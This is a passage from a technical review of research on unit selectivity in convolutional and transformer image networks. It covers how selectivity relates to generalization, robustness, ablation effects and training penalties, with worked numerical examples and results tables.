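The two units are equally selective, but V responds much less to the car's side. If the network had to recognise this car from the side without having seen it from that angle, U would be more useful.

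As the number of training combinations rose, accuracy on the held-back combinations and the median specialization score in the last convolutional layer both rose substantially. Accuracy on new images of familiar combinations fell, because each car and each angle had become more varied.

Madan and colleagues found a similar contrast when they changed the architecture. They compared networks that shared convolutional layers between the two tasks with separate networks for each task. The separate networks had more specialized units and did much better on the held-back combinations. The shared networks did equally well or slightly better on familiar combinations.

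Madan and colleagues tested whether separate networks did better because they have more units in total. Doubling the number of units in every layer of a shared network hardly changed its accuracy. The advantage of separate networks also appeared in five architectures.

It is plausible that specialization helps networks recognise new combinations, but the experiments behind this conclusion changed the training data or the architecture, not specialization itself. More varied data could improve the features in many ways besides making units more specialized. The specialization score also combines selectivity with invariance, so the trend doesn't show that selectivity alone would help.

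### Forecasting performance on new classes

Chou and colleagues asked whether measurements on familiar images can predict how useful a network's features will be for classes it has never seen. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, froze them and then trained linear probes to recognise the classes of CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. For each architecture and training algorithm, they tried four learning rates, four levels of weight decay and three random starting points, for a total of 48 combinations. All the networks learned their training images almost perfectly and scored between 88 and 95 per cent on the test images, but the accuracy of the linear probes varied widely.

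Activation sparsity, the study's closest measure to filter selectivity, correlated weakly and inconsistently with probe accuracy, as did ordinary test accuracy. Two measures of the geometry of each class, effective dimension and effective utility, correlated strongly with probe accuracy across architectures, training algorithms and datasets.

Both measures treat a photograph's activations as a point in space. If the last layer has 512 filters, each photograph is a point in 512 dimensions, and all the photographs of one class form a cloud. Effective dimension is roughly the number of independent directions in which the cloud spreads. If lighting, posture and colour each move the point in a different direction, the cloud has a higher effective dimension than one that lies along a single line. The calculation gives more weight to the points that matter most for drawing a boundary between classes.

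Effective utility runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the network compresses the clouds more than is useful for separating them. It approaches 0 if every cloud shrinks to a single point. The two measures come from a formula for how many dimensions are needed to separate the classes:

N = P · D / (U · (1 + 1/R²))

P is the number of classes, D is the effective dimension, U is the utility, and R is the size of the clouds relative to the distance of their centres from the origin. N is the smallest number of randomly chosen dimensions in which a linear boundary separates the classes at least half the time. With two classes, D = 10, U = 0.9 and R = 1, N is 20 / 1.8, or about 11. If D falls to 5, N falls to about 6.

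A low dimension thus makes the familiar classes easier to separate, but it predicted worse performance on new ones. Chou and colleagues interpret this as overspecialization. A network that needs to recognize only goldfinches and sparrows can ignore bill length, which might be essential for telling other species apart. Low utility also predicted worse performance.

They then applied these findings to 20 architectures in a public collection, each with an older and a newer set of trained weights. The newer weights always have higher ImageNet accuracy. For example, one network from the RegNet family improved from 77.95 to 80.88 per cent, but its effective dimension fell from 11.06 to 8.60. When linear probes used its features to identify types of aircraft, accuracy fell from 42.75 to 25.86 per cent.

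The rule was to choose the weights for which both dimension and utility were higher. It gave a clear choice for 14 of the architectures in their published results, and Chou and colleagues tested each choice on nine datasets. The forecast was right in 92 of the 126 cases, or 73 per cent. They compare this with 37.22 per cent for choosing the weights with the higher ImageNet accuracy. That lower figure corresponds to 67 of 180 cases, which would be all 20 architectures. Their published accuracies make it possible to compare different rules on the same 126 cases:

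| Rule | Right choices out of 126 |
|---|---|
| Higher effective dimension and utility | 92 (73%) |
| Always the older weights | 85 (67%) |
| Higher ImageNet accuracy, which means always the newer weights | 40 (32%) |

One case was a tie. The geometric rule is far better than choosing by ImageNet accuracy, but only slightly better than always choosing the older weights. It chose the older weights for 13 of the 14 architectures, so its entire advantage over that approach comes from the other one. Eight of the 14 belong to the RegNet family. The newer training recipes may have lowered both the features' dimension and their usefulness for other tasks, so these results alone can't show that measuring the geometry helps much once the recipe is known.

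The CIFAR-10 experiments are stronger evidence because they compare many networks of the same design and width. The training settings could still have caused both the geometry and the probe accuracy. If so, raising a network's effective dimension might not improve the network, but effective dimension could still be used to forecast which network will do better.

The best predictor also depends on how the new images differ. When Chou and colleagues kept the ten original classes but added noise, blur and similar damage to the photographs, ordinary test accuracy predicted best, though not always reliably. Untrained networks have a very high effective dimension but poor features, so effective dimension is useful only for comparing trained networks with similar accuracy.

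### Robustness and the number of concepts

CLIP networks keep much more of their accuracy than ordinary classifiers when recognising ImageNet's classes in sketches, artworks or unusual photographs. To find out what distinguishes them, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) compared 39 networks in *Interpreting CLIP*. These included robust CLIP networks, CLIP networks trained further on ImageNet, and networks that were not robust. The non-robust networks typically lost more than half of their ImageNet accuracy on these images.

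One measure was kurtosis across the last layer's units for a single image, averaged over many images. Tripp had used nearly the same quantity to measure population sparseness, but this version gives a normal distribution a value of 3 instead of 0. The non-robust networks all had values close to 3, while many of the robust CLIP networks had much higher values. Further training on ImageNet lowered both kurtosis and robustness.

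High kurtosis here came from outlier features, a few units with activations far above the rest of the layer. These units need not be selective, because a unit with an enormous response to every image would raise the kurtosis just as much. Crabbé and colleagues suggest that large and varied training data produce both the outliers and the robustness. If so, the outliers could help identify robust networks without causing their robustness. Their absence is less informative, because the CLIP networks that were trained further lacked outliers but remained fairly robust.

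The other main measure was the number of concepts in the last layer. Crabbé and colleagues took the directions, or combinations of units, that each network's classifier uses. They counted a concept from Broden as present if activity along one of these directions identified images containing it with an average precision of at least 0.9. The robust CLIP networks had substantially more concepts than classifiers trained on ImageNet labels.

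The first version of the paper was titled *Robust multimodal models have outlier features and encode more concepts*. But robust CLIP networks differ from ordinary classifiers both in learning from captions and in training on more varied images. To separate these effects, Crabbé and colleagues included CLIP networks trained only on ImageNet photographs with text from the web. These networks aren't robust, yet two of the three versions had a relatively high number of concepts. The third, whose text also included tags, had barely more than a classifier trained on labels.

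The number of concepts therefore seems to depend on the text used in training, and the current version of the paper no longer presents it as a sign of robustness. Without those unusual networks, the comparison would have shown a clear but misleading relation between the number of concepts and robustness.

The robust networks also averaged several concepts per direction, from 3 in one CLIP network to 16 in another, and more than 10 in most. Crabbé and colleagues take this as evidence that the directions are highly polysemantic. Some of the overlap may arise because concepts such as "street" and "car" often occur in the same photographs, so a direction that identifies one will often identify the other. Even so, robustness in these networks doesn't require a separate direction for each concept.

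## Deleting units from trained networks

Ablation compares a network with a copy of itself in which some units are silenced, so it avoids the confounders that complicate comparisons between different networks. Any drop in performance must come from silencing those units. Researchers have used ablation to test whether losing selective units does more damage than losing unselective ones.

### Choices that affect the result

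The effect of deleting a unit can depend on the value that replaces its output. In the invented network described earlier, the first filter's response averages 101 to goldfinches and 99 to sparrows, and the second's averages 99 and 101. The network subtracts the second response from the first to label each bird, and gets 92 per cent right. Setting the first filter to zero makes the difference about −100 for every bird, so the network labels them all sparrows and accuracy falls to 50 per cent. Fixing the filter at its mean of 100 gives an average difference of +1 for goldfinches and −1 for sparrows, and accuracy falls only to 84 per cent.

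Morcos and colleagues found the opposite in real convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, where setting a filter's output to its mean did more damage than setting it to zero. This is probably because many filters output 0 for most images. If a filter outputs 20 for five photographs in a hundred and 0 for the rest, its mean is 1, a value it never produces. Setting its output to zero changes it for five photographs, while setting it to the mean changes it for all hundred. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, could not reproduce the difference consistently. In their networks, the less damaging value depended on the layer and the training method. Both groups used zero for their main experiments.

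Conclusions about selective units can also depend on whether researchers silence one unit or many, and on whether they measure accuracy for all classes together or for each class separately.

### Networks that memorize

Morcos and colleagues first asked how much networks depend on individual units, selective or not. They trained some networks with correct labels and others with some or all of the labels shuffled among the images. Shuffled labels follow no pattern, so a network can learn them only by memorizing the images. Morcos and colleagues expected memorization to use more of a network's capacity, so that deleting a random unit would be more likely to remove something the network needed.

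They silenced more and more units in random order and measured accuracy on the training images after each step. Accuracy fell from near 100 per cent to chance. Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy much sooner than those trained on correct ones, although a network with more wrong labels did not always lose accuracy sooner than one with fewer.

The pattern also appeared without shuffled labels. Among 200 networks of the same design trained on CIFAR-10, the five with the best test performance withstood deletion better than the five with the worst. In another experiment, Morcos and colleagues trained two networks with each of 96 combinations of training settings. The area under the deletion curve had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy. In random draws of 48 combinations, the one with the largest area was among the five most accurate 83 per cent of the time.

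Deletion curves might therefore help choose between networks when no test images are available. But they measure how much a network depends on its units, not how selective those units are, and the training settings could have affected both the curves and the accuracy.

Networks trained with batch normalization withstood deletion much better, and their filters had lower class selectivity but more mutual information with the class. Each filter carried more information about the classes in total, but that information was spread over several classes. This led Morcos and colleagues to suspect that selective filters might be unnecessary, or even harmful.

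### Selectivity and the cost of deletion

They tested this by silencing units one at a time and comparing each unit's class selectivity index with the resulting increase in test loss, a measure of error that also takes the network's confidence into account. In a fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so silencing a more selective filter tended to increase the loss less. This negative correlation came mostly from early layers, and later layers showed no relation. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, selective filters were no more important than unselective ones.

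A filter with low class selectivity can still be selective for a visual feature, such as vertical edges. Ukita (2018), in *Causal importance of orientation selectivity for generalization in image recognition*, measured selectivity for edge orientation rather than class. According to Amjad and colleagues' summary, silencing orientation-selective filters in early layers did more damage than silencing unselective ones, while deletions in deeper layers had little overall effect. Edge detectors with low class selectivity could produce both this result and the negative correlation for class selectivity. Morcos and colleagues had warned that their findings might not apply to feature selectivity.

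The importance of a visual feature also depends on how the network was trained. *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* compares standard training with training meant to imitate early visual development. The network trained the second way depended relatively more on first-layer units that respond weakly to colour or prefer coarse patterns.

In *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020) silenced each of the 4,096 units in fc6 and fc7 of AlexNet and VGG-19. Selectivity was negatively correlated with the increase in loss in these later layers too, at −0.43 for fc6 and −0.09 for fc7 in AlexNet, and −0.32 and −0.10 in VGG-19. Silencing some of the selective units even lowered the loss.

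These improvements were small. Deleting one highly selective unit lowered the loss by 0.051 per cent of its original value, while deleting a less selective one raised it by 0.293 per cent. Such changes may not alter any predicted label. Kanda and colleagues also tested only the five images per class that the intact network handled best, so the results may not hold for difficult images.

Kanda and colleagues then examined 597 units in AlexNet's fc6 that had above-average selectivity and whose deletion lowered the total loss. Deleting one of these units typically increased the loss for its preferred class and reduced it for the others. The reduction is almost guaranteed, because the other classes make up 999 of the 1,000 and the units were chosen because deleting them lowered the total. The increase for the preferred class is more informative, because it shows that the network was using these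 units even though it performed better overall without them.

When Kanda and colleagues silenced many units at once, the network performed best if the remaining units were a mixture of selective and unselective ones. So the selective units were useful as a group, even though losing any one of them made little difference.

### Damage to individual classes

Deleting a unit can severely reduce accuracy on a few classes while barely changing overall accuracy. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) measured accuracy for each class separately in AlexNet and ResNet-18. One AlexNet, trained to recognise 365 types of place, had a conv5 unit that responded to beds. Silencing it reduced overall accuracy from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 points for bedrooms. Silencing a unit that responded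 to waterfalls reduced accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50 points.

Average accuracy hides most of the damage to a single class because it includes so many unaffected classes. With 365 equally common classes, a 50-point loss of accuracy in one class lowers the average by 50/365 = 0.14 points. Silencing an unselective unit that lowered accuracy by one point in every class would lower the average by 1 point, so that unit would look about seven times as important. Some classes also improved when a unit was silenced, which hid a little more of the damage, but Zhou and colleagues describe these gains as slight.

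Silencing a single unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points for more than half of the units in conv5. Overall accuracy fell by less than 1 point for every unit in the three convolutional layers that Zhou and colleagues plotted. With 365 classes, at least one would probably lose accuracy even if the changes were random, so these figures need a baseline. For comparison, they silenced random mixtures of units, made with the kind of rotation described earlier. The largest class losses were smaller for the mixtures than for the original units, so chance alone doesn't explain the effect.

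A unit's class selectivity correlated strongly with the largest accuracy loss its deletion caused in any single class, although deleting highly selective units reduced overall accuracy less. Zhou and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict which class would suffer most, using a unit's selectivity for each class. On units from two other copies of the network, it picked the correct class 38 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.3 per cent for a random guess among 365 classes. Selectivity can therefore help predict which images a network will get wrong if a particular unit fails, which is a different problem from predicting the errors of an intact network.

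In 2020, Bau and colleagues looked for the smallest groups of units that a class depends on. They silenced each of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on scenes, and ranked the units by how much accuracy on one class fell on the training images. They then silenced groups of units and tested the network on new images. The middle column shows the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from all other scenes, where guessing gives 50 per cent. The last column shows its accuracy at choosing among all 365 classes.

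| Units silenced | Ski resort or not (%) | All classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4 | 53.3 |
| 4 most important | 64.0 | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| The other 492 | 77.7 | 2.1 |

Twenty units, or 4 per cent of the layer, were enough to recognise ski resorts almost as well as the full layer, and without them the network did little better than guessing. Across all 365 classes, silencing the 20 most important units for each class reduced average accuracy to 53.0 per cent, while silencing the other 492 instead lowered accuracy by an average of only 3.6 points.

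The 20 ski-resort units were also useful for other scenes. Misclassifying every ski-resort image could lower the average accuracy over all 365 classes by at most 100/365 = 0.27 points, but the average fell by 0.7, so more than half of the loss must have come from other classes. The four most important units detected snow, mountains, houses and trees, which occur in many kinds of scene. Bau and colleagues found that the units that best matched a concept tended to be important for many classes. A filter can therefore be selective for a concept and important to the network without being selective for a class.

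### Weak responses and combinations

The class selectivity index ignores how strongly a unit responds. To take this into account, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, divided each layer's units into 16 equal groups by their selectivity for a class and their average activation. They measured selectivity as the difference between two average responses, without dividing by the sum. They then silenced one group at a time and recorded how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

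In AlexNet, VGG-16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet-101, silencing the group of units that was both most selective and most active caused the largest drop in performance. For bookcases, silencing this group in AlexNet's third convolutional layer lowered the correct class's rank by nearly 300 places. Silencing other selective groups often had little effect. Earlier studies may have found only a weak relation between selectivity and importance because they averaged over strongly and weakly active units.

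A linear probe could identify a class from units that responded more to other classes than to that one, but deleting those units did not affect the network's ability to recognise the class.

Unselective units can also be essential in combination with others. In the earlier example, species A has either a black crown or a yellow breast, and species B has both or neither. A network can separate them with a crown filter, a breast filter and a filter that responds only to both features together. If all four combinations are equally common, the crown filter responds to half the birds of each species and has a class selectivity index of 0. The "both" filter responds only to species B and has an index of 1. Silencing either of these two filters reduces accuracy by the same amount, from 100 to 75 per cent.

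### When filters duplicate each other

Deleting single units can also fail to reveal a property that the network depends on. Suppose a network has to separate 100 photographs of goldfinches from 100 of sparrows. In 90 of the goldfinch photographs, only the black crown is visible, and filters F1 and F2 both output 1. In the other ten, a leaf hides the crown but the yellow breast is visible, and only F3 outputs 1. None of the filters responds to sparrows. The network predicts a goldfinch if F1 + F2 + F3 exceeds 0.5.

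| Filters silenced | Goldfinches missed | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 |
| F1 | 0 | 100 |
| F2 | 0 | 100 |
| F3 | 10 | 95 |
| F1 and F2 | 90 | 55 |

The network needs the black crown to recognise 90 of the 100 goldfinches, but single deletions make the crown look irrelevant and F3 look like the only filter that matters. They reveal the yellow breast because only one filter carries it. The result of a single deletion therefore depends on concept sparseness as well as on how useful the concept is, which also limits what Guo and Farrell's one-by-one deletions can show.

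Duplicate filters can instead each look indispensable if later layers depend on both. If F3 counted double and the threshold were 1.5, losing either F1 or F2 would make the network miss all 90 crowned goldfinches, even though the remaining filter still carried the same information.

Redundancy like this occurs in real networks. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) reports that, in transformers trained to sort sequences, silencing certain components one at a time reduced accuracy by an average of 3.1 per cent, but silencing them together reduced it by 43.8 per cent.

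Chen, Ding and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*, proposed that selective filters seem unimportant because they are redundant. For each filter, they generated an image that activated it as strongly as possible, then counted as substitutes the other filters in the layer that responded to the image even more strongly. In the early layers of networks trained on CIFAR-10, selective filters had more substitutes. The relation weakened in later layers and was absent in a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. Chen and colleagues did not silence the substitutes to check whether they could replace the selective filters. Their count could also be misleading, because a filter whose responses are always small will seem to have many substitutes.

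Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026), in *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, measured a filter's overlap with the rest of its layer by the average of

−½ ln(1 − ρ²)

over all the other filters, where ρ is the correlation between the two filters' activations. A correlation of 0.9 contributes 0.83 to the average and one of 0.5 contributes 0.14. They also measured how much variation in the input each filter captures. They compared these two measures with task relevance, which depends on how closely a filter's activation follows the margin between the correct class's score and the highest other score.

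In three network designs trained on CIFAR-100, how much input variation a filter captured was almost unrelated to its task relevance, with an average rank correlation of 0.012 within layers. Input variation and overlap were better than task relevance for identifying removable filters. In VGG-16, however, choosing the filters with the smallest weights worked better than using any other single score.

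Two filters can have similar average overlap even when only one of them has an obvious replacement. In a layer of 512 filters, a filter with one near-perfect copy (ρ = 0.999) and no other correlations has about the same average overlap as one that has a correlation of 0.11 with every other filter.

### Deleting many units in order

Amjad and colleagues deleted units cumulatively because the networks were so redundant that deleting a single unit often had almost no effect. They trained fully connected networks on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10, with 35 to 50 copies for each setting. They ranked the units by several measures and silenced them in order, starting from either end of the ranking.

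Two of the measures were mutual information with the class and a selectivity measure based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The selectivity measure compares how often a unit is active for one class with how often it is active overall, and uses the class with the largest difference. With ten equally common classes, a unit active for every image of one class and no others has a selectivity of log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits but only 0.47 bits of mutual information. A unit active for every image of exactly five classes and no others has 1 bit of each, so it is less selective but more informative about the class.

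When Amjad and colleagues ranked all the units of a digit network together, silencing the *least* informative units first did more damage than silencing units at random. Most of these units were in the first layer, and all the later units depended on its general features. When they ranked the units within each layer separately, the result usually reversed. In networks with ReLU, silencing the most informative or selective units first did the most damage. Combining the layers had hidden this pattern, just as combining narrow and wide networks can reverse the relation between selectivity and accuracy.

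Amjad and colleagues suggest that this reconciles their results with those of Morcos and colleagues. It can't be the full explanation, because Morcos and colleagues also examined each layer separately and found either a negative relation or none. Batch normalization may explain some of the difference, since Morcos and colleagues used it in their convolutional networks, and Amjad and colleagues got inconclusive results in networks that used it. The type of network and the use of single deletions may also have contributed.

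The deletion curves also show redundancy among the units. In the fourth hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 networks, the network lost its ability to classify images only after about 250 of the 500 units were silenced, starting with the highest-ranked. But 100 of those 250 were enough for full performance. Even a good ranking of individual units can therefore include many that aren't needed when the others are present.

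### Recent work, including vision transformers

Newer studies often silence groups of related units. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) identifies connected units that represent a concept across several layers. In vision transformers, silencing these groups reduced accuracy by 33.85 points, compared with 0.81 points for the same number of randomly chosen units. This is strong evidence that the networks depend on these groups, but the method selects units for their connections as well as their responses, so selectivity may not explain the drop in accuracy.

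Groups of face-selective units provide a more direct test. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) describes a model trained to place units with similar responses near one another. Silencing the most face-selective 10% of units in its vision encoder impaired its recognition of faces, and artificially activating face-selective units made it more likely to report a face whatever the image showed. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* also reports that silencing groups of similarly selective units impaired recognition in predictable ways. These results agree with Zhou and colleagues' finding that class-selective units matter most for the classes they prefer.

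Selective units are not always good targets for repair, however. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) tests a masked autoencoder, a network trained to fill in missing parts of images, on images with speckle, a grainy noise. The paper identifies 36 neurons that respond selectively to speckle, but restoring their activations to the values for clean images did not improve the reconstructions.

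Redundancy remains a problem in newer designs. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) studies a network that combines transformer and Mamba layers. The paper uses "selectivity" to mean that a layer adjusts its processing to each input, which is different from class selectivity. Turning off this adjustment in one layer lowered accuracy by at most 0.23 points. Turning it off in all the Mamba layers together caused between a fifth and a third as much damage as disabling those layers.

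### Whether selective units had to develop

Leavitt and Morcos object that deletion can't show whether a network needed to develop selective units. Silencing a unit removes all the information it carries, so accuracy may drop sharply even if the network would have worked equally well with that information spread over several units.

When Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet with batch normalization, deleting a single unit did less damage to individual classes than in the standard version, yet accuracy was similar. They also trained a version with dropout, which randomly silenced half of the conv5 units at each training step. Deleting a single unit in that layer then did far less damage to any class, while overall accuracy was only 2 per cent lower. So the standard network depended heavily on certain units for certain classes, but a network of the same size could learn the task almost as well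 with much less of this dependence.

A small effect from deletion also doesn't show that a unit was unimportant during training. A selective unit might help a network learn useful features early, then become redundant once other units carry the same information. Deleting it after training would then have no effect, even if the network would have learned less without it. Testing this requires changing selectivity while the network is learning.

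## Training networks to be more or less selective or sparse

Ordinary training produces selective units without explicitly rewarding selectivity. To find out whether networks need these units, Leavitt and Morcos changed the loss, the quantity that training reduces, by adding a term that rewards or penalizes selectivity.

### Adding selectivity to the loss

The new loss is

loss = cross-entropy − α · SI

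Cross-entropy, the usual measure of error, is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. SI is the network's average class selectivity index. When α is negative, selective units raise the loss, so training discourages them. A positive α encourages them, and α = 0 leaves training unchanged.

Suppose α is −1 and the average index is 0.35, so the term adds 0.35 to the loss. Lowering the index to 0.22 reduces the term by 0.13, so the total loss falls as long as cross-entropy rises by less than 0.13. For a single image, a rise of 0.13 means the probability of the correct class falls by about 12 per cent.

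Leavitt and Morcos left out the output layer, which has to be selective for classes. They trained 20 copies of each network for each value of α, each starting from different random weights. Their main network was a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes.

| α | Average selectivity | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 51.57 |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.60 |
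| −3 | 0.12 | about the same as for α = 0 |
| below −3.5 | below 0.10 | increasingly poor |
| +5 | above 0.35 | about 25 |

Ordinary training therefore made this network more selective than was best for its accuracy. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest value tested, α = 0.1. This fits the capacity argument.

Lowering selectivity did not improve accuracy in the other two networks, which learned the ten classes of CIFAR-10. In ResNet-20, Leavitt and Morcos could reduce selectivity by a factor of 2.5 with no effect on accuracy, while a reduction by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points. In a network based on VGG-16, a five-fold reduction lowered accuracy by half a point and a ten-fold reduction by about one point. Raising selectivity reduced accuracy in both networks.

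One possible reason for the difference is overfitting, which means learning details of the training images that don't carry over to new ones. Tiny ImageNet has 500 training images per class and CIFAR-10 has 5,000, so the ResNet-18 may have benefited more from any restriction on what it could learn. If so, other restrictions that don't change selectivity might produce part of the 2-point improvement.

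The effect also depended on the layer. Penalizing selectivity in only the first three layers was enough to improve ResNet-18. In the last three layers, the same penalty raised accuracy by less than half a point at best, and it lowered accuracy in ResNet-20. *Rewarding* selectivity in those layers lowered accuracy immediately in both networks. This may be because a filter pushed towards a single class loses information that several classes share, such as the fur that distinguishes cats and dogs from trucks. A shortage of filters is an unlikely explanation, since the last layers of ResNet-20 have 64 filters for ten classes.

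### Selective units that respond to most images

A unit can reach a high selectivity index by staying silent for almost every image. If positive values of α had produced such units, their inactivity could have caused the loss of accuracy. Leavitt and Morcos therefore counted how many images gave each unit a response above zero. In ResNet-20 with α = 0.7, most units still responded to at least 80 per cent of images, although accuracy had already fallen by 5 points. In ResNet-18, the share of units that were silent for more than half of the images did not exceed a tenth until α reached 10.

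Selectivity can thus rise without units becoming inactive for most images. Unit A in the earlier example responds to every class but has an index of 0.8. However, a filter counts as responding to an image if even one position in its activation map is above zero, so its map could be almost entirely zeros for every image. The result therefore doesn't show whether selectivity can rise without increasing the share of zeros within the maps.

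Dead units, which became common in ResNet-20 at high values of α, don't explain the loss of accuracy either. Leavitt and Morcos replaced ReLU with a leaky version that shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero. This eliminated the dead units, but accuracy still collapsed as α rose.

### Checking combinations of units

Penalizing selectivity in single units might only move it into combinations of units, as rotating a layer does. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this in two ways.

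The first test used canonical correlation analysis, which compares two layers while ignoring rotations and other reversible linear changes. If the penalty had only rotated the usual representation, a penalized network would be as similar to an ordinary network as to another penalized one. Penalized networks were less similar to ordinary networks than to each other for every negative α in ResNet-20 and for all but the weakest penalty in ResNet-18. The penalty therefore did more than rotate the representation, though combinations of units in the new representation may still be just as selective.

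The second check tested more directly whether combinations of units stayed selective. For each layer, the researchers searched for the rotation that gave the highest possible average selectivity. This upper limit fell as the penalty grew, so combinations of units had lost selectivity too. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the limit was nearly the same at every penalty strength, so these layers kept selective combinations even when their single units were unselective.

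The upper limit was always higher than the units' own index, but the two numbers aren't fully comparable because Leavitt and Morcos subtracted the lowest response in each direction before calculating the limit. This removes any constant background. In the earlier example with average responses of 101 and 99, removing most of the background would raise the index sharply without any rotation. Some of the gap between the limit and the units' own index may therefore come from the subtraction.

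### Damaged photographs and deliberate attacks

All of these accuracies are for unaltered images. In *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) applied the same term to networks and then tested them on images with ordinary damage, such as noise or blur, and on adversarial examples designed for one particular network.

Reducing selectivity improved accuracy on images with ordinary damage. In *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020), the expanded version of the work, ResNet-18's accuracy on damaged Tiny ImageNet photographs rose from 13.5 per cent to 17 per cent when it was trained to be less selective (α = −2). Accuracy improved for all 15 types of damage. Some of that gain could reflect better overall accuracy, so Leavitt and Morcos also divided each result by the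 accuracy on undamaged images. The less selective network still did better on 12 of the 15 types.

Adversarial images gave the opposite result. One attack calculates how the loss changes with each pixel value and shifts every value slightly in the direction that raises the loss. The other repeats this in many small steps. Under weak attacks, the less selective networks could do better because they started from a higher accuracy. As the attacks became stronger, the more selective networks did better. Elhage and colleagues had similarly found that small networks with more sharing of units were more vulnerable to attack.

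Leavitt and Morcos attributed the difference partly to stability. In less selective networks, a small change to the input could cause a larger change in the output. They also subtracted each layer's activations for the original images from those for the altered ones, and counted the independent directions needed to describe 95 per cent of the variation in these differences. The differences spanned more directions in less selective networks, and in the early layers this increase was much larger for attacks than for ordinary damage. They interpret this to mean that an attack can target the directions that matter for the classification, whereas noise and blur mostly miss them.

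Leavitt and Morcos then trained networks to be robust and measured their selectivity. AugMix, a training method that mixes altered copies of each image, lowered selectivity about as much as an α of −0.1 or −0.2. Training on adversarial images raised it. Leavitt and Morcos conclude that selectivity and robustness affect each other. But both methods change the training images, which could affect selectivity and robustness separately.

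Training networks to be more or less selective changed how well they classified artificially altered images, but made no clear difference to their accuracy on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs chosen because networks misclassify them.

### Selectivity in the first epoch

Leavitt and Morcos mostly kept α constant throughout training and used small images. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, used full ImageNet and asked when during training selectivity matters. They measured the selectivity index in a ResNet-50 after every epoch. It rose sharply in all four stages of the network within the first epoch. In the first three stages it then fell over the next few epochs and settled at a lower level, while in the last stage it stayed high.

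Deleting the most selective units from the first and third stages did more damage early in training than later, but even early on it did less damage than deleting random units. The selective units were more important than random ones only in the last stage, where this held throughout training.

Ranadive and colleagues then penalized selectivity in the first three stages with α = −20, training five copies of the network per setting. The network learned much less well when the penalty began with the first epoch, but its accuracy was close to that of an ordinary network when the penalty began after one epoch or later. Rewarding selectivity in the early epochs also lowered accuracy.

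They suggest that all the layers learn crude class detectors together at first, and that later layers rely on those in earlier ones. In support, they found that early and late layers represented images in similar ways during the first epochs and then diverged. The similarity is compatible with their explanation, but they didn't test whether later layers use the detectors in earlier ones.

The harm was also reversible. When Ranadive and colleagues switched the penalty off after four epochs, the network caught up by about epoch 20. With the penalty left on, it had not recovered after 60 epochs. So the network did not need the usual early rise in selectivity, although its selectivity may have risen later, once the penalty was gone.

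The strength of the penalty matters here. A network that guesses among 1,000 classes has a cross-entropy of ln 1,000 = 6.9. With an average index of 0.3, the penalty adds 20 × 0.3 = 6, almost as much, so at the start training may have put nearly as much weight on suppressing selectivity as on learning to classify. Applying the penalty from the start made little difference when α was −1.

The penalty also works differently when there are many classes. Leavitt and Morcos calculated the index separately for each batch, the group of images used for one update of the weights. Their Tiny ImageNet batches had 4,096 images, or about 20 per class. Ranadive and colleagues used batches of 256 images for 1,000 classes. A batch of that size contains about 226 different classes on average, most of them with a single image. If they also calculated the index on each batch, the penalty would have discouraged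 units from preferring individual images, which is closer to a penalty on lifetime sparseness. Leavitt and Morcos describe using the penalty with many classes as an open problem.

Ranadive and colleagues found the same difference between early and late penalties in ResNet-18 and ResNet-34. None of these experiments applied the term to a vision transformer.

### Making activations denser or sparser

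Huesmann, Garcia Rodriguez and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Activation Sparsity on Overfitting in Convolutional Neural Networks*, penalized sparsity instead of selectivity. Their measure compares all the filters of a layer at one position in the image, before ReLU. It turns the D activations a(1) to a(D) into shares that add up to 1,

p(i) = exp(a(i)) / (exp(a(1)) + … + exp(a(D)))

and calculates the entropy H of the shares with natural logarithms. The sparsity at that position is

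s = 1 − exp(H) / D

If four filters respond equally, exp(H) is 4 and s is 0. If the activations are 2, 0, 0 and 0, s is about 0.37. With four filters, s can be at most 0.75.

Huesmann and colleagues trained a small network with four convolutional layers on CIFAR-100. After four epochs, the test loss began to rise, a sign of overfitting, and sparsity rose in most layers at almost the same time. When they added a penalty on sparsity, the network no longer overfitted, even after 300 epochs. The table gives each version's highest accuracy.

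| Version of the small network | Peak accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | 38.5 |
| Dropout | 40.3 |
| Batch normalization | 49.5 |
| Penalty on sparsity | 51.2 |

The gain of nearly 13 points is large, but batch normalization alone gave 11 points. Huesmann and colleagues repeated each run only three times and trained the penalized network ten times as long as the others. They also tried two common penalties on large weights, but both networks scored well below the unmodified one, which suggests that their settings were poorly chosen. Sparsity also rose with overfitting in VGG-16, ResNet-50 and Xception, but they report the benefit of the penalty only for the small network.

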